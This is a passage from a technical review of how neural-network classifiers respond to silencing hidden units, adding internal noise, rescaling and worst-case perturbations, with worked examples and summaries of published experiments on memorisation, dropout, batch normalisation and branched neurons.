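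Units that are at zero on a particular image violate the first condition. Add 990 units to the ten-unit network, each with a weight of 0.1, and suppose they are all at zero on this photograph because they respond to other things. Silencing all 990 changes nothing. Noise of SD 1 on every unit again raises the error rate to 37.6%, because the added units contribute random values to the score. Noise proportional to activation would leave them at zero, and the error rate would stay at 0.08%.

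Additive noise has a fixed size, while multiplicative noise is proportional to the activation. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova, 2026) compared the two in networks trained on MNIST. The smallest network had one hidden layer of 20 sigmoid units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, and classified about 94% of test digits correctly. Its accuracy stayed almost level up to a standard deviation of about 0.14 for additive noise and about 0.45 for multiplicative noise. At a standard deviation of 1.4, accuracy was 31.6% with additive noise and 47.8% with multiplicative noise.

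Part of this difference arises because multiplicative noise is weaker than additive noise of the same nominal strength when activations are below 1. Each unit adds aᵢ²hᵢ²σ² to the variance of a score under multiplicative noise, compared with aᵢ²σ² under additive noise. By the matching rule, multiplicative noise with an SD of 1.4 should do about as much harm as silencing two thirds of the units at random. Maksimov and colleagues didn't run that test, and with only 20 units the match would be rough.

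### Noise that several units share

So far the noise on each unit has been independent. On a physical chip, a change in temperature or voltage can disturb many units in the same way at once. Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, derived how both kinds of noise pass through a layer. For additive noise with the same SD σ on every unit, the results are

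variance from independent noise = σ² × (sum of the squared weights)

variance from shared noise = σ² × (sum of the weights)²

The weights in each of the four networks in the table add up to 1, so shared noise of SD 1 gives them all the same error rate of 15.9%. Every unit carries u, so adding the same random number to every unit has the same effect as adding it to u. More copies can't help, because they all carry the same error.

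Shared noise therefore harms the ten-unit network more than independent noise does, and harms the cancelling pair less. In a layer of 200 units with equal weights, shared noise produces 200 times as much variance as independent noise. In the cancelling pair, the weights of 5 and −4 largely cancel the shared noise, just as they do the two copies of the signal.

A network can also be immune to shared noise. Suppose one unit carries u with a weight of 0.5 and another carries −u with a weight of −0.5. The score is u, but the weights sum to zero, so the shared noise cancels. Independent noise of SD 1 still causes a 7.9% error rate. Silencing either unit halves the score but doesn't change any answers.

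Training may produce something similar. In *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (2025), networks trained without noise lost much of their accuracy under shared additive noise, while those trained with it kept almost all of theirs, even when the noise was stronger than in training. Weights that nearly cancel the shared noise would explain this, although the accuracy curves alone don't establish that the weights do so.

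Where noise enters the network also matters. *Impact of white noise in artificial neural networks trained for classification* (2024) reports that additive noise in the hidden layer lowered accuracy markedly, whether the units shared the same noise or each received its own, while additive noise in the output layer had almost no effect. Shared noise in the output layer cannot change the predicted class, because adding the same number to every class score leaves their order unchanged.

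### A difference that comes only from the units' scale

Two networks can respond differently to noise even though they compute the same function in essentially the same way. In *Synaptic balancing*, Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2021) studied this in recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Their argument applies to any unit for which multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number. This is true of linear and ReLU units but not sigmoid units.

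Divide all the weights and the bias leading into such a unit by a positive number c, and multiply all its output weights by c. The unit's activation changes from h to h/c and its output weight from a to ca, so its contribution is still

ca × h/c = ah

Nothing downstream changes, so the network gives the same scores for every input. Setting the unit to zero still removes the same amount, ah. Setting it to its mean also has the same effect as before, because the mean shrinks along with the activation.

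Noise with a fixed SD of σ does not shrink, so the variance it adds to the score goes from a²σ² to c²a²σ².

Applying this to the ten-unit network with c = 10 changes the activations to +0.1 or −0.1 and the output weights to 1. You can still silence any nine units without an error. But noise of SD 1 now adds a variance of 10 to the output instead of 0.1, and the error rate rises from 0.08% to 37.6%, the same as the thousand-unit network's.

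Scaling the noise to each unit's own spread removes the artefact. The rescaled units vary a tenth as much as before, so they receive noise of SD 0.1, and the error rate returns to 0.08%. This correction doesn't help the thousand-unit network, because its activations already range between −1 and +1. Its 37.6% error rate comes from opposing terms that cancel, and rescaling individual units cannot turn it into the ten-unit network. The one-unit network falls to chance when its unit is silenced, whatever the scale.

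Fixed-size noise can make a network look brittle just because its activations are small. In a classifier without feedback loops, you could make a layer's noise tolerance as high as you liked by enlarging its activations and shrinking its output weights to match. Stock and colleagues point out that the layer's units then respond more strongly to fluctuations in their own inputs. This matters if the earlier layers are noisy too. The network's response to noise in its original input doesn't change, because the function from input to output is the same.

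Recurrent networks usually have a best compromise between strong incoming and strong outgoing connections. Stock and colleagues scored each connection by multiplying its squared weight by the average squared slope of the sending unit's activation function. They then derived a rule that rescales each unit until its incoming and outgoing connections have equal total scores. They applied the rule to trained networks of 256 units that had to combine a signal over time according to context. The original and balanced networks performed identically without noise, but the original networks deteriorated faster as the noise in the hidden units grew.

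Ordinary training choices can affect this scale. Stock and colleagues prove that a penalty on large weights drives a recurrent network towards a form of balance. They also cite earlier findings that gradient descent without such a penalty preserves each unit's initial imbalance. Two classifiers could therefore tolerate fixed-size noise differently partly because they started with different random weights.

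### From one layer to a deep network

Silencing or adding noise to units in an early layer affects the scores through the later layers. For small changes, the derivative of a score with respect to unit i's activation, written gᵢ, summarises this effect. The score changes by approximately gᵢ times the change in the activation. The table of these derivatives for all units and scores is called the Jacobian.

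We calculate a derivative by multiplying the weights and slopes along each path from the unit to the score, then adding the products. Suppose a unit feeds two later units with weights of 2 and −1, and these feed the score with weights of 0.5 and 3. The first later unit is an active ReLU, with a slope of 1, and the second is switched off, with a slope of 0. The derivative is 2 × 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0 × 3 = 1. It can differ for another image because different units are active.

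The earlier formulas still hold approximately if gᵢ takes the place of the output weight aᵢ. Independent noise adds a variance of about the sum of gᵢ²σᵢ². For silencing, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, derived the mean and variance of the change in an output when each unit of a layer crashes to zero with a small probability p:

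average change ≈ −p × sum of gᵢhᵢ

variance ≈ p × sum of gᵢ²hᵢ²

These match the single-layer results, because p(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the product gᵢhᵢ, so it doesn't affect the silencing test, but the effect of fixed-size noise depends on gᵢ alone.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the formulas with two extreme networks, in which every one of n inputs equals 1. One network averages all n inputs, and the other uses only the first. Both output 1, and random crashes with probability p lower that output by p on average. But the variance is about p/n in the network that averages and p in the one that uses a single input. With 100 units and a crash probability of 1%, the standard deviations are about 0.01 and 0.1. The two networks can therefore be told apart by the variation between random draws, but not by the average drop in the score.

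An experiment on MNIST supports the use of the variance. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained networks of about 100 sigmoid units with ten dropout rates from 0 to 6%, then crashed 5% of the first layer's units at random. Networks trained with more dropout should tolerate crashes better, so the researchers checked which measures put pairs of networks in the order of their dropout rates. These are the shares of pairs in the wrong order, where random ordering would give 50%:

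| Measure | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Variance from the formula | 3.6% |
| Measured error in the outputs after crashes | 5.6% |
| Measured accuracy on test images after crashes | 17.7% |
| Average change from the formula | 40.8% |

The average change was little better than chance, as you would expect from the two extreme networks. Accuracy was also a fairly coarse measure, because it changes only when a predicted label flips. The experiment used dropout rate as a proxy for robustness, so it doesn't show that the formula predicts a damaged network's accuracy equally well.

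The calculation takes about as long as a single pass through the network. An exact answer would require testing every possible set of crashed units. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that even approximating the average error to a fixed precision is intractable in general (NP-hard). Their approximation assumes crash probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, layers of at least about 100 units, and a smooth network in which neighbouring units compute similar things.

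They also show that silencing each unit with a small probability barely changes the average loss of a fully trained network. To a first approximation, silencing has the same average effect as slightly shrinking the unit's weights, and small weight changes do not affect the loss at its minimum. A very low probability of silencing can therefore leave the average loss almost unchanged even if no unit has a backup. The remaining effect, which the approximation leaves out, grows faster than the probability of silencing.

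Noise in an early layer often does more harm than noise in a later one, because it passes through more of the network. Maksimov and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 20 units and added noise to one layer at a time, after the activation function. Accuracy fell most with noise in the first hidden layer and least with noise in the last. One reason may be that averaging reduces the noise only once, in the next layer. Each unit there receives a mixture of the same noisy activations, so the units' errors become partly shared, and later layers can't average shared errors away.

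Maksimov and colleagues instead explain this by saying that each set of weights multiplies the variance. In their networks, the squared weights leading into a unit added up to between 13 and 24 on average for the layers after the first. But the slope of their sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so each later hidden layer also divides the variance by at least 16. We therefore can't conclude from the weights alone that the noise grows. Semenova and colleagues found that in networks whose units all average their inputs equally, noise doesn't build up from layer to layer as long as the slope stays below 1.

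Wider networks tolerated the noise better, as did networks in which Maksimov and colleagues replaced each noisy unit with three identical ones and averaged their outputs. When the noise is independent, averaging helps because each copy has a third of the original weight. By the variance formula, the three together add 3 × (a/3)²σ² = a²σ²/3, a third of the original variance.

### Where the linear account fails

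The Jacobian describes the effects of small changes to the network's activations on a given image. Silencing is often a large change, and even moderate noise can push a unit into a region where its slope is different.

Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, which is called saturation. Suppose a sigmoid unit receives a sum of 6, all of it from one earlier unit. Its activation is 0.998 and its slope is only about 0.0025. Noise that moves the sum to 5 or 7 changes the activation only to 0.993 or 0.999. Silencing the earlier unit moves the sum to 0 and lowers the activation to 0.5. That is a fall of 0.498, while the slope predicts a fall of only 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. Noise at the input has little effect because the unit is saturated, but silencing the input ends the saturation.

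Saturation explains why it matters whether noise enters a unit before or after the activation function. Maksimov and colleagues tried both with the same trained networks, and accuracy was much higher when the noise entered before the activation function. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so noise of SD 1 in a unit's summed input leaves an SD of at most 0.25 in its activation. Multiplicative noise also did more harm than additive noise when it entered before the activation function, and less when it entered after. This is probably because a unit's summed input, unlike its sigmoid activation, can be much larger than 1, and multiplicative noise grows with it.

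ReLU units have a threshold, so noise added before the ReLU can shift the average score. Suppose a unit's summed input is zero, making its activation zero, and noise of SD 1 is added to that sum. The ReLU turns negative values into zero and passes positive ones through, so the average activation rises to about 0.4. If 100 such units each feed a score with a weight of 0.1, the noise raises the score by about 4 on average, whereas silencing all 100 would not change it. The rule that noise does not change the average score holds only for noise added after the last nonlinear step.

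The Jacobian can also fail to predict the effect of silencing when a unit has a threshold. If a ReLU unit's inputs sum to −2, its slope is zero, so the linear account predicts that silencing any of them has no effect. But if one input contributes −3, silencing it raises the sum to 1, and the unit switches on. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that their approximation fails for ReLU units, and their guarantees require smooth activation functions.

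For these reasons, the formulas are most reliable for small noise, rare silencing and the layer just before the scores. Two networks with the same Jacobian at an image can respond to it quite differently when earlier layers are heavily damaged.

### Random noise and the worst possible change

A network that survives random noise may still fail under a different perturbation of the same size. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all n activations.

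For a linear score, the most damaging perturbation of a given length changes each activation in proportion to its output weight, with the opposite sign. If its length is L, it lowers the score by L × A, where A is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Independent noise of SD σ on each of n units has a length of about σ√n and changes the score by an SD of σA. For noise of length L, that SD is about L × A/√n, so the worst-case change is about √n times the typical random change.

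In the thousand-unit network, when u is +1, lowering the activation of each positively weighted unit by 0.01 and raising that of each negatively weighted unit by 0.01 lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, to zero. A slightly larger change in the same direction reverses the answer, although each activation moves by only about 1% of its size. Because A is 3.16, random noise with an SD of 0.01 would change the score by only about 0.03 and would practically never cause an error. In the ten-unit network, the shortest perturbation that brings the score to zero changes every activation by 1, which is the same as silencing all ten units.

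*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a version of this result for perturbations of a classifier's input. For a linear classifier with d input dimensions, random noise must be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to flip a label. The paper extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal scores, is nearly flat close to the input, and reports accurate estimates for several deep image classifiers. The layers after a hidden layer also form a classifier, with the hidden activations as its input, so the argument also applies to noise in those activations wherever the boundary is flat enough.

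*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 dimensions in which a linear classifier was at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to the worst-case perturbation. This bound is lower than 50, the square root of 2,500, because noise begins to flip some labels well before its typical effect is as large as the margin.

A perturbation can be dangerous even when it is restricted to a small fraction of the possible directions. Fawzi and colleagues also considered the worst perturbations within a random set of m directions in a d-dimensional space. The shortest one that flips a label is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest with no restriction. With 1% of the directions available, it is only about ten times as long.

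Silencing can be a worst-case perturbation of this restricted kind. In the thousand-unit network, switching off ten positively weighted units changes each of their activations by 1, for a total length of 3.16. This is ten times the overall minimum of 0.316, but no shorter change to those ten units brings the score to zero. Switching off an eleventh positively weighted unit makes every answer wrong. Ten units picked at random all have positive weights only about once in 1,000 draws, so random tests would usually miss such a set, as with the critical filters in Inception-v3.

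## What have experiments found when networks face more than one kind of damage?

Silencing hidden units and adding noise to them have tended to give the same ranking of robustness when researchers compared broad groups of networks, such as those that had memorised their training labels and those that had learned a general rule. Rankings have reversed more often in comparisons between tasks, network designs and other kinds of damage, although few of these comparisons used both silencing and noise.

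### Networks that memorise fail both tests sooner

Morcos and colleagues tested both silencing and noise on the same kinds of network. They reasoned that memorising unrelated labels takes more information than learning a rule. A memorising network should therefore use more of its capacity, and a random disturbance should be more likely to disrupt something it depends on.

To control how much a network memorised, they shuffled a chosen fraction of the training labels. Each class kept the same number of images, but the shuffled labels were unrelated to the images. They trained three kinds of network on this data: the fully connected MNIST network, with 512 units in each hidden layer; an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10; and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. All reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training images, so the damage curves started at about the same accuracy.

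The researchers silenced units in every hidden layer of the MNIST network, but only in the last three layers of the two convolutional networks. They silenced each network's units in ten random orders, and the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly sooner. However, a network trained with more shuffled labels sometimes outlasted one trained with fewer.

The noise test covered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The networks trained on shuffled labels were again more sensitive, and this time the difference was consistent. Morcos and colleagues scaled the noise to each unit's variance, so differences in activation size can't explain this result. Smaller margins could explain it, regardless of how many units the network relies on.

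### Agreement between groups says little about single networks

Suppose you test three memorising and three generalising networks, and score how much silencing and how much noise each one tolerates:

| Network | Units silenced before accuracy halves | Noise before accuracy halves |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising A | 20% | 0.3 |
| Memorising B | 25% | 0.2 |
| Memorising C | 30% | 0.1 |
| Generalising D | 60% | 0.8 |
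| Generalising E | 65% | 0.7 |
| Generalising F | 70% | 0.6 |

The silencing and noise tests both separate the groups, and the rank correlation between the tests is 0.54. But within each group, the two tests rank the networks in exactly opposite orders, so the network that tolerates silencing best tolerates noise worst. The group curves of Morcos and colleagues are compatible with both this pattern and close agreement between the tests. Plotting each network's noise result against its silencing result would show which pattern holds.

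For single networks, Morcos and colleagues report evidence only from silencing. They trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and the same architecture, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. The five networks that generalised best tolerated silencing better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, the area under the silencing curve jumped between clusters instead of changing smoothly with generalisation error, though the two were still related within clusters. Morcos and colleagues suggest that the jump may come from the particular solutions training found.

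The correlation of 0.914 between this area and test accuracy comes from their separate set of 192 networks, which differed in learning rate and batch size. To see how useful the correlation was, they repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area. These are the shares of draws in which the pick was among the best settings, with the shares expected from guessing:

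| The pick was | Largest area | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The best setting | 13% | 2% |
| Among the best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| Among the best 10 | 98% | 21% |

The chosen setting's test accuracy averaged about 1 percentage point below the best available. The silencing curve therefore worked well for ruling out poor settings without test images, but choosing by it seldom led to the best one. These results don't show that tolerance of silencing causes good generalisation, since the learning rate could affect both.

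### Batch normalisation and dropout

Morcos and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation and four without, then silenced feature maps in ten random orders. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's summed input during training, using the input's average and spread over a batch of images. The networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to the silencing.

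Networks trained with batch normalisation also had less selective feature maps. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity by taking a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, subtracting its average for all other classes, and dividing by the sum of the two. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Although selectivity fell with batch normalisation, the mutual information between a map's activity and the class rose, so each map conveyed a little about several classes. Spreading information across maps would explain why these networks tolerated silencing. The comparison didn't include noise, so it doesn't show whether batch normalisation also helps networks tolerate noise.

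Dropout gave a more limited benefit. The MNIST networks trained on random labels, with 2,048 units per hidden layer, lost accuracy soon after the fraction of silenced units exceeded the dropout fraction used in training. Networks trained on the true labels lost much less accuracy past that point, and the dropout fraction made little difference to their robustness.

Some simple arithmetic shows why a memorising network might make just enough copies to survive dropout, as Morcos and colleagues propose. Suppose each piece has four copies, a random share f of the units is silent, and the right label requires 20 different pieces. A piece disappears only if all four copies are silent, which has a probability of f⁴. All 20 pieces therefore survive with a probability of (1 − f⁴)²⁰:

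| Share silenced | Four copies, 20 pieces | Five copies, 20 pieces | Four copies, 5 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| 30% | 85% | 95% | 96% |
| 40% | 60% | 81% | 88% |
| 50% | 28% | 53% | 72% |

With a dropout fraction of 0.2, a fifth copy would raise the survival rate in training by only about 2 percentage points, so training only weakly favors adding one. At 50% silencing, a fifth copy would almost double the rate. The last column covers labels that depend on fewer pieces, as they might in a network that has learned a general rule. Four copies then give a much higher survival rate, which would explain why the networks trained on true labels withstood more damage than the others.

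### Three kinds of damage in one AlexNet

Cheney and colleagues removed units, removed connections and added noise to weights in the same trained AlexNet, so differences between networks can't explain their results. Removing 30% of a layer's units also removes 30% of its incoming connections, so they could compare removing whole units with removing the same number of scattered connections. Removing units did significantly more harm than removing connections in every layer and at every share from 10% to 90%, except at 90% in the second convolutional layer, where the two did about equal harm.

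Cheney and colleagues suggest that a unit may detect a feature that no other unit detects. Removing the unit would lose that feature, whereas a unit that has lost only some of its inputs can still detect a degraded version of it. They offer two possible explanations for the tolerance to scattered damage. Several connections may convey the same information, which would be redundancy, or each unit may depend on only a few of its connections and ignore the rest, which would not be.

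The earlier matching rule for noise and silencing can be used to compare weight noise with removing connections at random. The weights in these layers average close to zero, so noise with the same spread as a layer's weights is about as large as a typical weight. Under the rule, noise of this size is equivalent to removing half of the connections at random. It reduced accuracy by less than 6% of its original value in the layers after the second convolutional layer, while removing half of the connections reduced accuracy by up to 10.5% in the top three convolutional layers. The two kinds of damage had similar effects at similar levels of damage, although the rule is only a rough guide in a deep network.

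The early layers were also the most fragile in all three tests. Removing half of the connections into the first convolutional layer left top-5 accuracy at 0.269, and doing the same to the second left it at 0.607. Accuracy stayed well above both values when the later layers were damaged in this way. Removing half of the first layer's units reduced the network's accuracy by more than 95% of its original value.

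The first layer's curves had the opposite shapes to those of the later layers. Scattered removal lowered accuracy almost linearly, with a linear fit accounting for 93% of the variation. Removing whole units caused most of the drop early on, and a linear fit accounted for only 72%. Cheney and colleagues suggest that the first layer's filters work as a set, so the rest are of little use once some are missing.

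Damage to an early layer also passes through more layers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the losses were much the same for the third, fourth and fifth convolutional layers. Early layers also aren't always fragile. When Cheney and colleagues applied noise with the same spread as the weights to the second convolutional layer of VGG-16, accuracy fell by only 3.6%. Noise twice as large lowered it by 15.3%.

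### The same accuracy, but easier or harder tasks

Two networks with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much damage they survive, simply because one has an easier task. Jankowski and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units to tell two classes apart. The easy MNIST task was to distinguish 0 from 7, and the hard one was 7 from 9, which look more alike. They trained 100 networks for each task and damaged them without retraining.

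Researchers removed connections from networks trained on easy and hard tasks, starting with the smallest weights. The easy-task networks held their accuracy for longer. They also held up better when random noise was added to the weights. The gap was larger when the researchers binarised the networks, replacing each weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign. The easy-task networks remained fairly accurate, while the hard-task ones fell almost to chance.

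Removing the smallest connections from a binarised hard-task network unexpectedly made its accuracy rise sharply at a certain point. For some shares of removed connections, the network outperformed the version with its original weights. Removing connections at random or removing the largest weights didn't have this effect. Moderate noise also improved the binarised networks, but only if Jankowski and colleagues added it before binarising.

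An invented unit shows how damage could help. It has one weight of 1 and 20 weights of 0.01, and all of its inputs are 1:

| Treatment | Sum from the large weight | Sum from the 20 small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 | 0.2 |
| Binarised | 1 | 20 |
| Small weights removed, then binarised | 1 | 0 |
| Noise between −0.5 and 0.5 added, then binarised | 1 | about 0, give or take 4.5 |

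Binarising makes 20 unimportant connections as strong as the important one. Removing the 20 solves the problem. Moderate noise reverses about half of their signs, so they mostly cancel, but it is too weak to reverse the large weight. Weaker noise would leave the small weights' signs unchanged, and much stronger noise would scramble the large weight's sign too. Jankowski and colleagues found this pattern. Noise much smaller than the spread of the weights didn't help, and noise much larger made accuracy nearly random. Deliberately reversing the signs of the smallest weights also helped. They conclude that the gain comes from suppressing unreliable signs and doesn't mean the weakest weights are the most important.

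They then measured the accuracy lost to binarising for every pair of digits. All pairs started above 98%. Afterwards, accuracy had barely changed for 0 and 3 but had dropped to about 50% for 1 and 7. They also rearranged the weights while keeping the sign of every connection. The pairs that lost the most accuracy from binarising also tended to lose the most from rearranging (rank correlation 0.96). This may be because both kinds of damage preserve the signs of the individual weights but discard their sizes.

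All of these probes change weights. The hidden units still respond to the image, so the results don't show what would happen if the units themselves fell silent or became noisy.

### Removing units and shaking their weights

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) came closer to a paired test in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* by damaging the same groups of units in one trained network in two ways. They removed units, and they added noise to the attached weights. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 90 and outputs the remainder when the sum is divided by 91, so it is a classifier with 91 classes. Its hidden units form clusters, and the responses of units in a cluster rise and fall at related frequencies as the inputs increase.

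The noise test multiplied each weight attached to a cluster by eˢ, where s is a random number centred on zero. The network's loss remained stable even when s had a standard deviation of 0.225, which changes a typical weight by a factor of between 0.80 and 1.25. In the removal test, two clusters of four units could each be removed entirely with little change in accuracy.

By the matching rule, this much noise is equivalent to losing only about 5% of the connections at random, so it was a far milder test than removing a whole cluster. Noise could still reveal large weights that cancel between two units in a cluster, which removal would miss because removing both units would do no harm. Independent noise would disturb that balance, so the stable loss is evidence against very large cancelling weights in these clusters. The result comes from a single network trained on a small arithmetic task,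 so it is weak evidence about image classifiers.

### Losing pulses in a spiking network

*Dynamical Alignment* compares two ways of feeding handwritten digits to a spiking network of the same design. A sparse encoding makes the network fire rarely, with much of the information in the timing of the pulses. The other encoding makes many units fire together. With the sparse encoding, accuracy collapsed after 10% of the pulses were lost. The other encoding produced the shoulder described earlier, with accuracy still above 90% after 40% were lost.

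The paper attributes the difference to redundancy, but the two modes also differed in activity. The sparse mode used about 4 million pulses and the other about 20 million. After losing 40% of its pulses, the busier mode still had about 12 million, three times as many as the sparse mode had when intact. Removing the same percentage of pulses therefore left the two modes with very different amounts of signal. This doesn't rule out redundancy, since the spare pulses may be what protected the network.

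The paper calls its test neuron silencing, but the test deletes random pulses. This is milder than silencing a fixed set of units, because every unit can still fire some of the time. Adding false pulses would be closer to noise injection. A code that depends on precise timing might cope badly with false pulses too, but the deletion curves can't show whether it would.

### When noise tolerance and silencing tolerance reverse

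A recent comparison of artificial neurons with branches found a clear reversal, though it applied the noise to the images. In Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, each neuron is a tree of compartments modelled on dendrites, the branches through which a biological neuron receives its inputs. Signals pass from the outer branches to the cell body. Each outermost branch receives an excitatory input E and an inhibitory input I, and combines them in one of two ways:

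additive rule: E − I

shunting rule: E / (1 + E + I)

The result then passes through a learned activation function. Safaai and colleagues trained networks of 64 such neurons on clean CIFAR-10 images. With four levels of branches, the two rules gave similar accuracy, but they responded differently to damaged images and to internal silencing:

| Damage | Which rule did better |
|---|---|
| Strong random noise on every pixel | Shunting |
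| Strong brightening or dimming of the whole image | Additive |
| Replacing all outermost branch outputs by their means | Additive |

Safaai and colleagues found that networks with a shunting rule coped better with noisy pictures than those with an additive rule, but were much more vulnerable to the loss of internal signals. At a noise level of 0.3, the shunting networks' retention was 12.4 percentage points higher. Replacing the outputs of all the outermost branches with their averages lowered accuracy by 26.1 points in the shunting networks and by 1.2 in the additive ones.

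The loss with the additive rule was small largely because the rest of the neuron made little use of the outermost branches' outputs, so it isn't evidence of backups. Safaai and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in each branch affected the cell body, and found that changes in the outermost branches had much less influence in the additive networks.

The brightness result shows that a network's robustness is hard to predict from one of its parts. Strong changes in brightness harmed the shunting networks more than the additive ones, even though the shunting rule responds less to brightness. If E is 3 and I is 1, doubling the brightness doubles the additive result from 2 to 4 but raises the shunting result only from 0.6 to 0.67. Safaai and colleagues point out that the constants in the rule, the learned activation functions and the final readout all affect the response.

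The reversal also depended on the shape of the neurons. With a single level of branches, the additive networks kept more of their accuracy under pixel noise. In another test, Safaai and colleagues spread the same 6,000 inputs per neuron over 2 compartments instead of 120. This raised the shunting networks' accuracy under strong noise by 13.9 points and slightly lowered it on clean images. Each compartment then pooled many more inputs, so random errors could average out. Noise in the hidden units would enter after some of this pooling, so the same design might not protect against it.

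### Does training against one kind of damage protect against another?

A simple calculation shows why the protection may not carry over. Suppose that training minimises the squared difference between a network's score and a target. Noise that averages zero adds its variance to this error, so training with noise favours networks in which the variance is small. Dropout has a similar effect. The variances are those given earlier for independent noise and random silencing, except that the one for dropout is divided by (1 − p)², because training usually enlarges the surviving activations to keep the average score the same. Here are the added errors for three invented networks that all give a score of +1 or −1:

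| Network | Noise, σ = 1 | Dropout, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit with activation ±1 and weight 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One unit with activation ±10 and weight 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Ten units with activation ±1 and weight 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Training with noise can reduce the error from noise by enlarging the activation of a single unit. The network then tolerates the noise, but its accuracy still falls to chance when that unit is silenced. Enlarging the activation doesn't reduce the error from dropout, because rescaling a unit doesn't change the effect of silencing it. Spreading the signal over ten units lowers both errors. Dropout should therefore be more likely to protect against independent noise than noise training is to protect against silencing. This prediction could be weakened by a penalty on large weights, which discourages enlarging activations, or by noise scaled to each unit's activation,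 which removes the benefit of enlarging them.

The AlexNet experiment offers some evidence that dropout protects against a related kind of damage, the loss of connections. AlexNet's designers had used dropout in its first two fully connected layers, and accuracy fell by less than 5% even when Cheney and colleagues removed 80% of the connections into either layer. They credit dropout, but they had no AlexNet trained without it for comparison. These layers are also wide, with 4,096 units each, and Nanda and colleagues found in ResNet50 that wide layers can spread information without dropout.

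Protection against hardware faults is less reliable. Morais (2021), in *Robust Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks on four image collections, including one of traffic signs, and flipped bits in the processor's registers while the networks classified test images. Neither dropout nor added redundancy consistently improved fault tolerance. Ranger, which restricts activations to their normal range, and a modified training method called Stimulated Dropout did. Stimulated Dropout helped most but took a lot of computation.

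The way computers store numbers may explain this. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Dropout prepares a network for missing activations but not for enormous ones. Averaging copies doesn't help much either, because the average of one such value and three healthy copies is still about 4 × 10³⁷. Restricting the range of activations removes most of the error, even though it adds no redundancy.

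Networks trained with noise for use in hardware have shown narrower transfer. *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* reports protection that extended to stronger shared noise, which is the same kind of damage at a higher level. If this protection comes from weights that cancel shared noise, those weights could still let independent noise through, and they may not help when a unit is silenced.

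Dropout doesn't fully protect a network against targeted silencing, as Ghorbani and Zou found with their face classifier. Dropout had silenced units at random during training, so it would almost never have silenced the 30 most important filters together while leaving most of the others active.

To test directly whether training against one kind of damage also protects against the other, researchers could start with identical untrained networks and train some with dropout, some with hidden noise and some with neither. They would then silence units and add noise in all of them. Scaling some of the noise to the spread of each unit's activations would show whether the noise-trained networks had become more robust or had only enlarged their activations.

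## What must be matched before two models can be compared?

Two models can be compared fairly only if they have comparable training, are damaged by the same amount at the same kind of place, and are scored in the same way. Changing any one of these conditions can reverse their ranking, even if every measurement is correct.

### The number of units or their share

Silencing 50 units removes half of a 100-unit layer but only a twentieth of a 1,000-unit layer. Suppose that accuracy holds until the narrow layer has lost 40 units and the wide layer has lost 200. The wide layer tolerates the loss of five times as many units, but they make up a smaller share of the layer, 20% against 40%.

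Whether to match models by the share or the number of units silenced depends on the question. If every unit on a chip has the same probability of failing, a wide layer will lose more units than a narrow one, so it makes sense to match the share. If each fault disables a fixed number of units whatever the layer's size, it makes sense to match the number.

Casper and colleagues plotted their damage curves against the percentage of units silenced. To compare networks of different widths, however, they divided each network's count of dispensable units by the size of the widest network rather than its own. A wider network can therefore rank higher on their measure than a narrower one with the same share of dispensable units.

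The choice between replacing the same number of outputs and the same fraction also matters within a single network. The branched neurons of Safaai and colleagues had 3 compartments next to the cell body, then 9, 27 and 81 at the outer levels. Replacing one output per neuron with its average therefore affects a third of the innermost level but only 1/81 of the outermost. The innermost level mattered most in this test. It still mattered most when they replaced a third of the outputs at every level, but the shunting networks then showed much greater dependence on the outer levels.

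### Units that no longer respond

Two layers of the same width can contain very different numbers of working units. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, trained fully connected networks with ten hidden layers on MNIST. From about the 25th epoch, hidden units in the plain networks began to stop responding to the image, although accuracy on held-out images kept rising. By the end, only 67 to 78 of 1,000 sampled units still varied from image to image. In networks with an added rule called lateral inhibition, which adjusts each unit according to the activity around it in the layer below, 901 of 1,000 still varied.

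Silencing 50 of the 1,000 units at random would therefore remove three or four working units from a plain network and about 45 from one with lateral inhibition. Silencing half of each network would be fairer, because both would lose about half of their working units. But if a researcher silenced the least active units first, a plain network could lose more than 900 units before losing one that responded to the image.

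Leaving out the inactive units can reverse a result. Cohen and Gilmore linked units whose activations were correlated, then counted the units with no links. On MNIST, about 70% of units in the plain network had no links, compared with 22% in the network with lateral inhibition. When they counted only units that still responded, the plain network's figure fell to 17%.

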